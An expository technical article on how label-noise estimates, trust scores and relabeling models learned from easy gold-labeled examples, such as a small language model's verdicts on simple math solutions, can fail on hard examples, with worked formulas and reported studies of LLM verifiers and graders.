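# Applying noise estimates and relabeling models fitted on easy gold examples to hard examples

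## Gold labels, weak labels and what is learned from comparing them

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labeled examples, and the labels a developer can afford in bulk often include errors. Crowd workers rush, automatic rules mislabel some examples, and small language models make mistakes when grading other models' answers. A common remedy is to have experts check a small sample of the examples. The developer compares the experts' labels with the cheap ones and uses the comparison to correct the labels that nobody checked. But experts mostly check examples that are easy to check, so the correction is based on easy examples, while the labels that most need correcting tend to be on hard ones.

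Suppose a small language model has marked 100,000 written solutions to mathematical problems as sound or flawed. Mathematicians have time to verify 1,000 of them, and nearly all of these are simple. They contain short arguments, use school methods and address problems with known answers. The developer wants to train a larger model to judge both simple and hard solutions.

The small model is the *weak supervisor*, though a hurried person could also fill that role. Its marks are *weak labels*. The mathematicians' verdicts are *gold labels*, meaning labels that the developer trusts to be correct. The 99,000 solutions with only a weak label form the *pool*, and the larger model that will learn from the pool is the *strong model*.

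Three papers each cover part of this situation. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, combined a small trusted set with a large untrusted one, but assumed that both come from the same distribution of examples. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on a weak model's labels, without any gold labels. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, supplied reliable solutions for easy competition problems and only the questions for hard ones. *Easy-to-hard generalization* generally means performance on hard examples after training only on easy ones. The mathematicians' case has gold labels on easy examples and weak labels on all examples, so the developer can hope to learn something about the weak labels from the easy examples and apply it to the hard ones.

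### What the developer can learn from the verified part

Each example x (here a solution) has a true label y and a weak label ỹ. The developer knows all three for the 1,000 verified solutions.

**Noise rates.** The pairs of gold and weak labels go in, and out comes a small table of error frequencies. Suppose that 600 of the verified solutions are sound and 400 flawed, and that the weak supervisor marked 540 of the sound ones and 120 of the flawed ones as sound. (These numbers, like all the others attached to this case, are invented.) It was wrong on 180 solutions, an overall *noise rate* of 18%. Splitting the errors by true label gives the *noise matrix*:

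| True label | Marked sound | Marked flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Flawed | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Each entry is a probability p(ỹ | y), the chance of a weak label given the true one. (Some authors put the true classes in the columns instead.) The matrix does not pick out the wrong labels, but it can correct totals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat almost exactly this case: a language model marks answers correct or incorrect, and a small human-checked set supplies its error rates. Their correction, which goes back to a 1978 paper on screening tests, is

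true share sound = (share marked sound + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where q₁ is the probability that the judge passes a sound solution and q₀ the probability that it catches a flawed one. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a pool in which the supervisor marked 54% of solutions as sound really contains (0.54 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 40% sound ones. The matrix can also enter the training of the strong model. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, list loss correction among its uses, a family of techniques that adjust the training objective so that a model fitted to noisy labels approaches the one that clean labels would have produced.

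**Trust scores and weights.** Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, define the *trust score* of an example's weak label as the estimated probability that the label is correct. To learn it, they check weak labels against known answers on a set of examples and train a small network to predict whether a label is correct from the weak model's internal activations. A developer can then drop the labels with low scores, or keep them all and weight each one by its score in training. *Purity*, the share of correct labels among those kept after filtering, measures how well dropping worked.

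A **relabeling model** takes an example, usually with its weak label, and outputs a new label. Relabeler, the system in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), estimates the most probable clean label from the input's features and the observed noisy label. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an older variant by Li and colleagues, in which a network trained only on the gold labels predicts labels for the pool. The final training target is a weighted average of that prediction and the weak label. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the network is of little use where it is less reliable than the weak labels.

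A trust score estimates p(y = ỹ | x, ỹ), the probability that the weak label is the true one, while a relabeling model estimates p(y | x, ỹ) for every possible label. With only two labels, they are equivalent. If the weak label is "sound" and its trust score is 0.3, the probability of "flawed" is 0.7, and the developer may as well reverse the label. With many possible labels, or free-form answers, a low trust score suggests that the weak label may be wrong but doesn't identify the right one.

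### Class-conditional and difficulty-dependent noise

Whether a noise matrix from the gold set fits the pool depends on what the weak supervisor's errors depend on. Under *class-conditional noise* they depend on the true label alone:

p(ỹ | y, x) = p(ỹ | y) for every example x.

Every flawed solution then has the same 30% chance of being labeled sound, whether the flaw is an arithmetic slip or a gap in a ten-page argument. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) distinguishes this from the simpler *symmetric noise*, where every class has the same error rate and the errors spread evenly over the other classes. It contrasts both with *instance-dependent noise*, where p(ỹ | y, x) may differ between examples, and notes that difficult or ambiguous examples are more likely to get wrong labels.

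The kind of instance-dependent noise that matters here is *difficulty-dependent noise*, in which the rate or kind of error changes with how hard the example is. A supervisor might miss more flaws in hard solutions than in easy ones. It might also make a new kind of error, such as rejecting sound arguments that use methods it does not recognise.

De Juan and colleagues observe that the class-conditional assumption remains standard and that methods built on it have worked in practice even where the noise may vary between examples. For two labels, the assumption reduces the supervisor's errors to two error rates, which 1,000 gold labels are enough to estimate fairly well, whereas an unrestricted p(ỹ | y, x) is a separate unknown for each example. However, Burns and colleagues describe the errors of their weak models as instance-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

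A noise matrix still exists when noise depends on difficulty, but it becomes an average over whichever examples went into it:

p(ỹ | y) = Σₓ p(ỹ | y, x) · p(x | y).

The supervisor's average error rate on each class depends on the mix of examples in that class, p(x | y). Suppose half of the pool is simple and half is hard, and 60% of the simple solutions and 20% of the hard ones are sound. Flawed solutions then make up 60% of the pool, and two thirds of them are hard. If the supervisor detects 70% of simple flaws but only 40% of hard ones, it detects 50% of flaws across the pool, compared with 70% on the simple gold examples. If it also accepts 90% of sound solutions, it would mark 66% of the pool as sound. Applying the correction formula with the gold set's rates would lower that estimate to 60%, still well above the true share of 40%.

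Lee and colleagues' correction remains valid when the mix of examples changes if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is truly correct, which is the class-conditional assumption. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, stresses that reusing a judge's error rates in a new context is justified only if the rates are effectively the same there.

Trust scores learned on simple examples can be wrong on hard ones even when the noise is perfectly class-conditional. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a "sound" mark is right depends on both the noise matrix and how common sound solutions are. If the matrix above holds for all examples and 60% of simple solutions are sound, a "sound" mark on a simple solution is right with probability 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or 82%. If only 20% of hard solutions are sound, the probability for a hard solution is 0.18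 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. The supervisor's error rates are the same in both groups, but it wrongly marks more hard solutions as sound because more of them are flawed. A trust score learned on the simple solutions would therefore be far too high on the hard ones unless its inputs also reflect that sound solutions are rarer there.

### Difficult for whom

So far "hard" has referred to several properties that don't always coincide. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, call difficulty inherently relative and sort earlier studies by whose difficulty they measured, since human ratings mostly correlate only weakly with difficulty for language models. Burns and colleagues likewise caution that chess puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa.

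For the *human checkers*, an example is hard if they struggle to establish its true label. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) say that such a problem can require special training, take longer, leave people less sure of their answer, divide equally qualified people, or have a reliable but expensive method of solution, such as an experiment. This sense of difficulty determines which examples get gold labels.

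An example is hard for the *weak supervisor* if its weak label is likely to be wrong, so this kind of difficulty determines where the pool needs correcting. An example is hard for the *strong model* if the model would get it wrong even after training on true labels. Burns and colleagues use one measure of this type, rating an example by the smallest model that consistently gets it right after training on true labels. Difficulty for the strong model limits what any correction can achieve. The strong model may also get an example right despite a wrong label if the example is easy for it.

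The gold set gives a misleading picture of the weak supervisor's errors to the extent that the examples people find hard are also hard for the supervisor. If the supervisor mostly failed at long multiplication, which a person with a calculator can check in seconds, the gold set would contain plenty of its errors. The gold set gives the right noise matrix for the pool when p(ỹ | y, verified) = p(ỹ | y). This holds if the noise is class-conditional, or if the examples to verify are chosen independently of what makes the supervisor err, for example by random sampling.

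The main obstacle to gold-labeling the random sample is the expert time it takes. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators checked 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems step by step, with three rounds of review. This took over 500 hours, or more than two and a half hours per solution. At that pace, 1,000 solutions would take 2,500 hours, and all 100,000 would take about 250,000 hours, more than a century of one person's working time. When a problem has a short known answer, a program can compare answers almost instantly, so the same budget buys many more gold labels for simple solutions. Existing labels are also more common for easier problems. Uzunoğlu and colleagues learn trust scores from MATH, a collection of competition problems with plentiful labels, because labeled training data are scarce for their actual target, the harder AIME contest.

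Using an easier check can also change what the gold label means. Pandit and colleagues point out that a model can reach a correct final answer through incorrect steps. A developer who checks only the final answer on simple problems but requires sound arguments on hard ones is comparing two different kinds of label, even if both are called gold.

Medicine has long had names for both parts of this problem. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) uses *spectrum effect* to mean that a diagnostic test's error rates differ with the patient or the disease. The review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes *partial verification bias*, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test, and patients who are positive on the test being evaluated are more likely to receive it. Leaving out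 the unverified patients then makes the evaluated test look better at detecting disease than it is.

### The question of transfer, and how studies score it

Noise rates, trust scores and relabeling models learned on easy examples carry over to hard ones under different conditions, so one can fail while another holds. Noise rates carry over if, within each class, the supervisor errs as often and in the same way on hard examples as on easy ones. A trust score carries over if the features that marked a label as reliable on easy examples go with the same probability of being correct on hard ones. A relabeling model has to produce correct answers on hard examples after learning from easy ones, which is itself the problem of easy-to-hard generalization.

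Most studies measure success at the end of the process, by the accuracy of the strong model, and many turn that accuracy into a recovery score of the form

recovery = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is usually the strong model's score after training on true labels. A recovery of 0 means the method scored no better than the floor, and a recovery of 1, or 100%, means it matched the ceiling.

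Studies use different floors when they calculate recovery. Burns and colleagues, who call their score *performance gap recovered*, use the weak supervisor's accuracy. Hase and colleagues use the accuracy of the strong model without any training on the task, arguing that an untrained strong model can greatly outperform a trained weak one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also use the untrained strong model. The choice matters a good deal. For example, a weak supervisor might be right 60% of the time, while a strong model scores 70% untrained, 72% after training on corrected labels and 80% after training on true ones. Recovery is then 12/20, or 60%, with the supervisor as the floor, and 2/10, or 20%, with the untrained strong model as the floor.

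Sun and colleagues chose not to compute a recovery score because their models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat the models trained on the full range, which are supposed to set the ceiling. The score is also unstable when the gap between floor and ceiling is narrow, since a one-point difference in accuracy can then change the recovery by tens of percent.

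## How weak supervisors' errors change with difficulty

Designers of school and aptitude tests have studied for decades how students' errors rise with difficulty, and their simplest formula applies directly to weak supervisors.

### The Rasch and GLAD models

The *Rasch model*, named after the statistician Georg Rasch, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, both on one scale:

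P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

When a supervisor's ability equals an example's difficulty, the label is right half of the time. For a supervisor of ability 1 and an example of difficulty −2, the gap is 3, and the label is right with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 95%. The probability falls to 73% at difficulty 0 and 27% at difficulty 2.

A score of 27% is plausible for questions with many possible answers. With two labels, though, a supervisor who has no idea can still guess and be right half of the time. The usual adjustment adds a floor, P = 0.5 + 0.5 × (Rasch probability), which halves every error rate:

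| Difficulty | Error, Rasch model | Error, with a 50% guessing floor |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 2% |
| 0 | 27% | 13% |
| 2 | 73% | 37% |

A developer whose gold examples all had difficulty −2 would estimate a noise rate of 2%, but the true rate at difficulty 2 is about fifteen times as high.

Language models follow the general shape of this curve. Kordi and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal bins by estimated difficulty. When they tested Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fit, accuracy fell consistently as the bins got harder. But these difficulty estimates match human ratings only weakly, so a developer can't infer them from what the experts found easy to check.

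Fitting the Rasch model requires knowing which answers were right. GLAD, an annotator model that Whitehill and co-authors published in 2009, does without that knowledge. As *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) explains, GLAD treats the true labels as unknowns and estimates them jointly with the annotators' abilities and the items' difficulties. It therefore needs several annotators per item but no gold labels. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) gives its central equation, which in words is

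P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness)),

where easiness, the inverse of difficulty, is never negative. Because GLAD multiplies where the Rasch model subtracts, the guessing floor is built in. As easiness shrinks towards zero, so does the product, and the probability approaches 50% whatever the ability. An annotator of ability 1 errs on 5% of items at easiness 3, on 27% at easiness 1 and on 48% at easiness 0.1. Ability can also be negative, in which case the annotator is wrong more often than right.

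GLAD thus models how item difficulty affects label noise, but it has only one accuracy for each pair of annotator and item. It therefore cannot represent a supervisor that rejects sound solutions more often as problems get harder but catches flaws as well as before, which is roughly how many language models behave. The older Dawid–Skene model gives every annotator a full noise matrix but leaves difficulty out.

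### Language models as judges of solutions

The most detailed curves come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each attempted 4,444 problems in mathematics, college-level knowledge and natural-language reasoning, 64 times per problem. The paper measured a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate on it. The same models then acted as verifiers. Each read a problem and a proposed solution, without the reference answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. These verifiers closely resemble the weak supervisor in the mathematicians' case, except that a solution here counted as correct if its final answer was right.

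As problems got harder, verifiers accepted fewer of the correct solutions across model families and all three subjects, but the rate at which they caught incorrect solutions showed no consistent trend. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one verifier in that study rejected 0.6% of correct solutions in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest quarter.

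According to Zhou and colleagues, the wrongful rejections occur because a verifier tends to solve the problem itself and compare answers. On a hard problem, it often compares a correct solution with its own wrong answer. In a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts on hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a solving mistake. This way of checking may also help explain the flat curve, because an incorrect solution usually disagrees with the verifier's answer even when the verifier's answer is also wrong, so the verifier still rejects it.

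The invented supervisor in the previous section had the opposite pattern, with error rates that rose only for flawed solutions. But even when a verifier misses the same share of flawed solutions at every difficulty, its overall noise rate can still rise, because more of the solutions to hard problems are flawed. Suppose a verifier misses 40% of flawed solutions at every difficulty, and that 90% of solutions to easy problems are correct but only 10% of solutions to hard ones are. With the two rejection rates that Gupta and Joshi give, it mislabels 4.5% of the easy solutions and 41% of the hard ones. Most of that rise comes from the larger share of flawed solutions, since the verifier would still mislabel 36% of the hard ones if it rejected only 0.6% of correct solutions, as it does on easy problems.

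The detection of flaws did depend on which model wrote the solution. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, and 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems where every solver had failed at least once, so differences between the problems do not explain the gap. Weak solvers contradict themselves or make arithmetic errors, while strong ones make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and reason consistently from it. Correct solutions by strong solvers were slightly more likely to be accepted than correct solutions by weak ones. Error rates estimated on a gold set of simple solutions by weak solvers could therefore be wrong for a pool of solutions by strong ones, even if the problems were equally hard.

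Two verifiers, the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, did not follow the flat curve. These models reason at length before giving a verdict, and they caught more flaws on easy problems than on hard ones in all three subjects. Two models are weak evidence, but Zhou and colleagues note a trend towards judges that reason this way. For such judges, both error rates may rise with difficulty.

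The experiments also show a limit to how far ability can make up for difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions, with correlations above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy averaged over correct and incorrect solutions levelled off at about 65%, and stronger solvers judged hardly any better. In the Rasch model, by contrast, the probability of a correct answer always rises with ability.

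A reference answer makes judging easier, but judges are still less accurate on hard items. Gupta and Joshi cite results from VerifyBench, a test of judges that can consult the reference, in which general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items and the best systems lost 8.

### Weak models trained on easy questions

The verifiers above were general-purpose models that had received no special training on easy examples. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, came closer to a developer who has gold labels only for easy questions. They trained a weak model, Qwen2.5-3B, on labeled multiple-choice questions and used it to label others for a stronger model. In one set-up they split each dataset at random, so that training and test questions were equally hard. In the other they trained the weak model on the easy part and tested it on the hard part. Its error rates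 were:

| Dataset | Random split | Trained on easy, tested on hard |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 46% | 57% |
| Quartz (qualitative relationships) | 19% | 19% |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 38% | 67% |

On Math-MC, only 33% of the weak model's labels for hard questions were correct, not far above the 27% that an untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored on the same questions. On Quartz, the weak model's error rate did not rise with difficulty. The difficulty ratings for ARC and Quartz came from a cross-validation procedure, while those for Math-MC came with the dataset, so "hard" may not mean the same thing in all three.

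The two columns differ in training data as well as in test questions, so part of the increase may come from what the weak model never saw in training. The table can't separate that effect from the difficulty of the test. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues kept the training data fixed. They trained the same kind of weak model on the easy part of Math-MC and tested it on mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The model got 29% of the elementary questions wrong, 50% of the high-school ones and 67% of the college ones.

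### Graders that compare final answers

Some weak labels come from a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a known answer. These programs make more errors on harder problems, even though they don't have to solve the problems and so should not be affected by mathematical difficulty itself.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based graders on solutions to questions from four mathematical datasets. Their standard was GPT-4o's judgments, which agreed closely with human judgments on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers that the graders accepted were correct. But on Skywork-OR1, a challenging dataset, the graders accepted only 78% of correct answers. They also accepted a smaller share of correct answers as solvers got stronger. For solvers that reason at length, one grader accepted 92%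 of correct answers on average, well below its rate for weaker solvers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only strong models can solve and whose answers the rules fail to recognise. Wrongful rejections by the language-model verifiers of Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, became slightly less frequent as solvers got stronger.

A rule-based grader's errors seem to depend more on the form of the answer than on the difficulty of the problem. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 226,000 answers that such a grader had rejected and found that 38.5% of them were correct. This is a share of the rejections, so it doesn't give the grader's error rate on correct answers. The most common causes were differences in language, formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. The share was highest, above half, in CN_K12, a set of Chinese school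 problems that are not the most advanced in the sample. For a grader of this type, a noise estimate from easy gold problems with awkwardly written answers could be too high for harder problems whose answers are plain numbers.

The balance between wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances also differs between supervisors. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% wrongful rejections and no wrongful acceptances for a rule-based grader, and 16.2% wrongful rejections and 33.6% wrongful acceptances for a language-model verifier. They also cite AceMath-7B-RM, a language model trained to score solutions, which rejected 39.2% of correct solutions and accepted only 2.0% of incorrect ones. We therefore can't predict which way a supervisor errs just from knowing that it is a language model.

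### Shared errors and accuracy below chance

If several supervisors erred independently, a developer could correct most of their mistakes on hard examples by majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli drew 1,000 sentence pairs evenly from low, medium and high levels of human disagreement and used the majority vote of 100 human annotators as the gold label.

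The judges' individual error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. With independent errors, fewer than one item in the thousand should have had all nine judges wrong, but there were 51. Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, 0.391, into a number of effective votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

Nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones would. For human annotators, the corresponding figures ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 on this dataset and two similar ones.

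All judges do worse on hard items, which could explain why they make errors together. Kohli tested this by simulating judges that erred independently but had the real judges' noise matrices at each of three levels of human disagreement. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time and the real panel 72%. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three. The true share may be larger, because human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what language models find hard. However, the judges also tended to make the same kind of error. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the confusions were wrong verdicts of "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the gold labels were contradictions.

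Errors of this sort undermine methods that infer the truth from agreement, such as GLAD. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 9% of them. Such a method would class all 319 items as easy and accept their labels. Kohli did not test GLAD, but found that the Dawid–Skene model closed at most 11% of the gap between real and independent panels, even with access to the gold labels.

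A single supervisor can also fall below chance. Zhou and colleagues observed this on hard reasoning problems with few answer options, and they again explain it by verifiers solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. Suppose the options are A, B and C, the right answer is A, and the verifier has settled on B. It then rejects every correct solution. It also accepts incorrect solutions that chose B and rejects those that chose C, so it rejects half of the incorrect solutions if the two are equally common. Its average accuracy over correct and incorrect solutions is 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With ten options, the same verifier would reject eight of every nine incorrect solutions and average 44%. Zhou and colleagues did not find the effect on their ten-option questions or in mathematics, where answers are open-ended.

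Neither the Rasch model with a guessing floor nor GLAD can represent a supervisor that is reliable on easy examples and worse than chance on some hard ones. Accuracy in the Rasch model with this floor never drops below 50%, and GLAD allows below-chance accuracy only for annotators of negative ability, who do worst on the easiest items. A developer loses nothing by discarding labels that are right half of the time, since they carry no information. Labels that are right a quarter of the time would be useful if reversed, but the developer can't tell which ones to reverse from gold examples on which the supervisor does well.

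### Wrong gold labels on very hard benchmarks

When many models agree on an answer that differs from the gold label, the label may be wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same non-gold answer. A language model with a search tool checked 998 of these questions against authoritative sources, and people validated the audit. The gold label was right in 65.4% of cases, where the models shared a mistake, and wrong in 23.8%. Most of the remaining cases were uncertain.

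On the hardest questions, even human experts often disagree. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 questions at or beyond graduate level. Experts from leading American research universities reviewed samples of 200 questions, and the question writers could reply. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) uses these reviews to estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, rising to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. FutureHouse, a research organisation, put the share of wrong or misleading answers in biology and chemistry at about 29%, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The spread from 18% to 29% suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the rule for calling an answer wrong. Disagreement doesn't establish who is mistaken,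 so none of these figures is an error rate for the experts.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the entire collection in *HLE-Verified*, using outside specialists, repeated attempts by several language models and a final decision by their own experts. They kept 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation accompanying an answer, so the share of wrong answers is lower than these counts might suggest.

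Other audits suggest the same pattern, though not uniformly. *Jais 3* (2026) mentions that the makers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, revised 28 of its 89 tasks, whereas an audit removed at most 3.1% of the items in any of fourteen established benchmarks. But Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. The dataset contains human judgments of single steps in solutions to competition mathematics, which is much easier than Humanity's Last Exam. Fine-grained labels seem to often be wrong even at moderate difficulty.

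Wrong gold labels distort any curve of error against difficulty. Suppose there are two labels, the supervisor errs with probability e, the gold label is wrong with probability g, and the two err independently. The supervisor then disagrees with the gold label with probability

e(1 − g) + (1 − e)g.

A supervisor that errs on 10% of examples at every difficulty can appear to do worse on hard examples because more of their gold labels are wrong. If 1% of the easy gold labels and 18% of the hard ones are wrong, the supervisor's apparent error rate rises from 11% on easy examples to 24% on hard ones.

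Zhai and colleagues revised the wording or answers of some questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Seven models scored between 8% and 20% on those questions before the revision and between 43% and 52% after it. Their scores on the full set rose by 8 to 12 points. A study that used the original answers as gold labels would have counted many correct answers as errors.

Wrong gold labels can also make a supervisor's measured error rate too low. This happens when the supervisor makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels, perhaps because both relied on the same outdated source, so its mistakes are counted as correct answers. A supervisor whose only errors matched the wrong gold labels on 18% of examples would appear to make none. Audits that use language models to find suspicious answers have a milder form of this problem, since they are less likely to flag a wrong gold label that the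 models also favour.

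## Noise rates measured on easy examples and applied to hard ones

Suppose the developer has enough gold labels on simple solutions, all of them correct, to estimate the supervisor's error rates on those solutions almost exactly. The developer then uses the noise matrix built from these rates to train the strong model, or to estimate how many solutions in the pool are flawed. If the supervisor has different error rates on hard solutions, the corrected result can be further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

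### Gold Loss Correction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their method Gold Loss Correction. It trains two classifiers and uses the gold set to connect them:

1. Train a first classifier on the pool's weak labels. For any solution, it outputs the probability that the supervisor would mark it "flawed", which is not the probability that it is flawed.
2. Run this classifier on the gold examples. Its average output over the truly flawed ones fills the "flawed" row of the noise matrix, and its average output over the truly sound ones fills the "sound" row.
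3. Train a second classifier to predict true labels. For each pool example, multiply its predicted probabilities by the matrix, which turns them into predicted probabilities of weak labels, and score those against the actual weak label. For each gold example, skip the matrix and score the prediction directly.

After training, the developer discards the matrix and uses the second classifier's own predictions.

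Step 2 averages probabilities because counting only each solution's most likely mark can distort the estimated noise rate. If the first classifier gives each of ten flawed solutions a 60% chance of a "flawed" mark, the average is 60%, as it should be, but counting the most likely marks would give 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this shortcut, and it usually ranked second to their own method. In the mathematicians' case, every gold solution also has a weak label, so the developer can count the supervisor's errors directly.

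Hendrycks and colleagues draw the gold set from the same source as the pool, "the true data distribution p(x,y)". If the gold set contains only simple solutions, step 2 averages over only those. The first classifier may have learned from the pool that the supervisor seldom marks long arguments as flawed, but the matrix won't reflect this, because the developer doesn't know which long arguments are flawed.

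Step 3 needs the stronger assumption that the noise is class-conditional, because it applies the same matrix to every pool example. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training directly on the gold labels helps with noise that varies between examples, but they attribute most of the method's gains to the matrix.

Those gains were large. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 5% of the training images had trusted labels, and the other labels flipped to a particular wrong class with some probability. Hendrycks and colleagues tested eleven values of this probability from 0 to 100% and computed the area under the curve of test error, which is roughly the average error. The area was 6.6% with Gold Loss Correction, 53.3% without any correction and 39.6% for a classifier trained only on the trusted images.

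However, the experiment provides no evidence about transfer to harder examples. Hendrycks and colleagues generated each wrong label from the image's true class alone, so a blurred image of a cat was as likely to be mislabeled as a dog as a clear one. They also picked the trusted images from the same dataset as the rest. Because the noise was class-conditional, a matrix estimated from any subset of the images would have worked equally well.

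They came closer to realistic noise by taking labels from a weak classifier that they had trained for only ten epochs. Only 40% of its CIFAR-10 labels were correct. These errors depended on the image, and the gains were smaller:

| Share of trusted labels | Test error, uncorrected | Test error, Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.3% | 26.9% |
| 5% | 27.1% | 21.9% |
| 10% | 25.9% | 19.2% |

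Noise correction could help less here because the uncorrected classifier was already far more accurate than its training labels. The trusted images still matched the pool in difficulty, so this experiment doesn't test transfer from easy to hard examples either.

### The correction for two classes

With two classes, a short formula gives the effect of a wrong matrix. For one solution, let s be the probability that it is flawed and q the probability that the supervisor marks it "flawed". Let a be the false-alarm rate, the chance that the supervisor marks a sound solution as flawed, and b the miss rate, the chance that it marks a flawed solution as sound. A "flawed" mark is either a caught flaw or a false alarm, so

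q = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + s(1 − a − b).

Solving for s gives

s = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

The first classifier in Gold Loss Correction estimates q. The second classifier, if it fits the weak labels well, arrives at this s. It predicts "flawed" when s is above one half, which happens when

q > (1 + a − b) / 2.

Suppose the supervisor makes few errors on the easy gold examples, with a = b = 0.05. On hard solutions, its false-alarm rate is still 0.05, but it misses 70% of flaws. A hard solution that is certainly flawed then has q = 0.30. The easy matrix turns this into

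s = (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.28,

so the second classifier calls the solution sound. With the true hard rates, the result would be

s = (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.25 = 1.0.

A 30% chance of a "flawed" mark is weak evidence of a flaw under the noise rates measured on easy examples, but conclusive under the true rates on hard ones. With the true rates, the threshold for predicting "flawed" drops from 0.50 to 0.175, because a supervisor that misses most flaws and rarely raises false alarms gives few "flawed" marks, nearly all of them correct.

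In this example, the easy matrix barely changes the classifier's estimate. Without any correction, the classifier would have given the solution a 30% chance of being flawed. Whenever a and b are equal, the threshold is 0.50, so the correction changes the classifier's confidence but never its classification.

The outcome is milder if both error rates on hard solutions rise to 35%. A certainly flawed solution then has q = 0.65, and correcting with the easy matrix gives 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67. The predicted class is right, but the classifier assigns a one-in-three chance that the solution is sound when the true chance is zero. This would matter if the developer used the probabilities to decide which labels to keep.

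Correction can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi's verifier, from the previous section, has a false-alarm rate of 0.6% on the easiest problems and 49.0% on the hardest. Suppose again that it misses 40% of flaws on both. A sound solution to one of the hardest problems has q = 0.49, so an uncorrected classifier would narrowly call it sound. The easy matrix gives

s = (0.49 − 0.006) / (1 − 0.006 − 0.40) = 0.81,

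and the classifier now calls it flawed with some confidence. On easy problems this verifier almost never raises a false alarm, so the easy matrix treats a 49% chance of a "flawed" mark as strong evidence of a flaw. On the hardest problems, that is just how often the verifier rejects sound work.

### Counting flawed solutions

The formula for a single solution also works for a group if q is replaced by the share of solutions marked "flawed" and s by the share that is truly flawed. This is the 1978 screening-test correction from the first section, known as the *Rogan–Gladen estimator* after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the estimator requires that a and b not sum to 1. If they did, the supervisor would mark flawed and sound solutions as "flawed" equally often, so its marks would carry no information.

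Suppose that 40% of the hard solutions are flawed. The supervisor, with its 70% miss rate, marks

0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 15%

of them as flawed. The easy rates turn this into (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 11%. The raw count of 15% was already much too low, and the correction moves it further from 40%.

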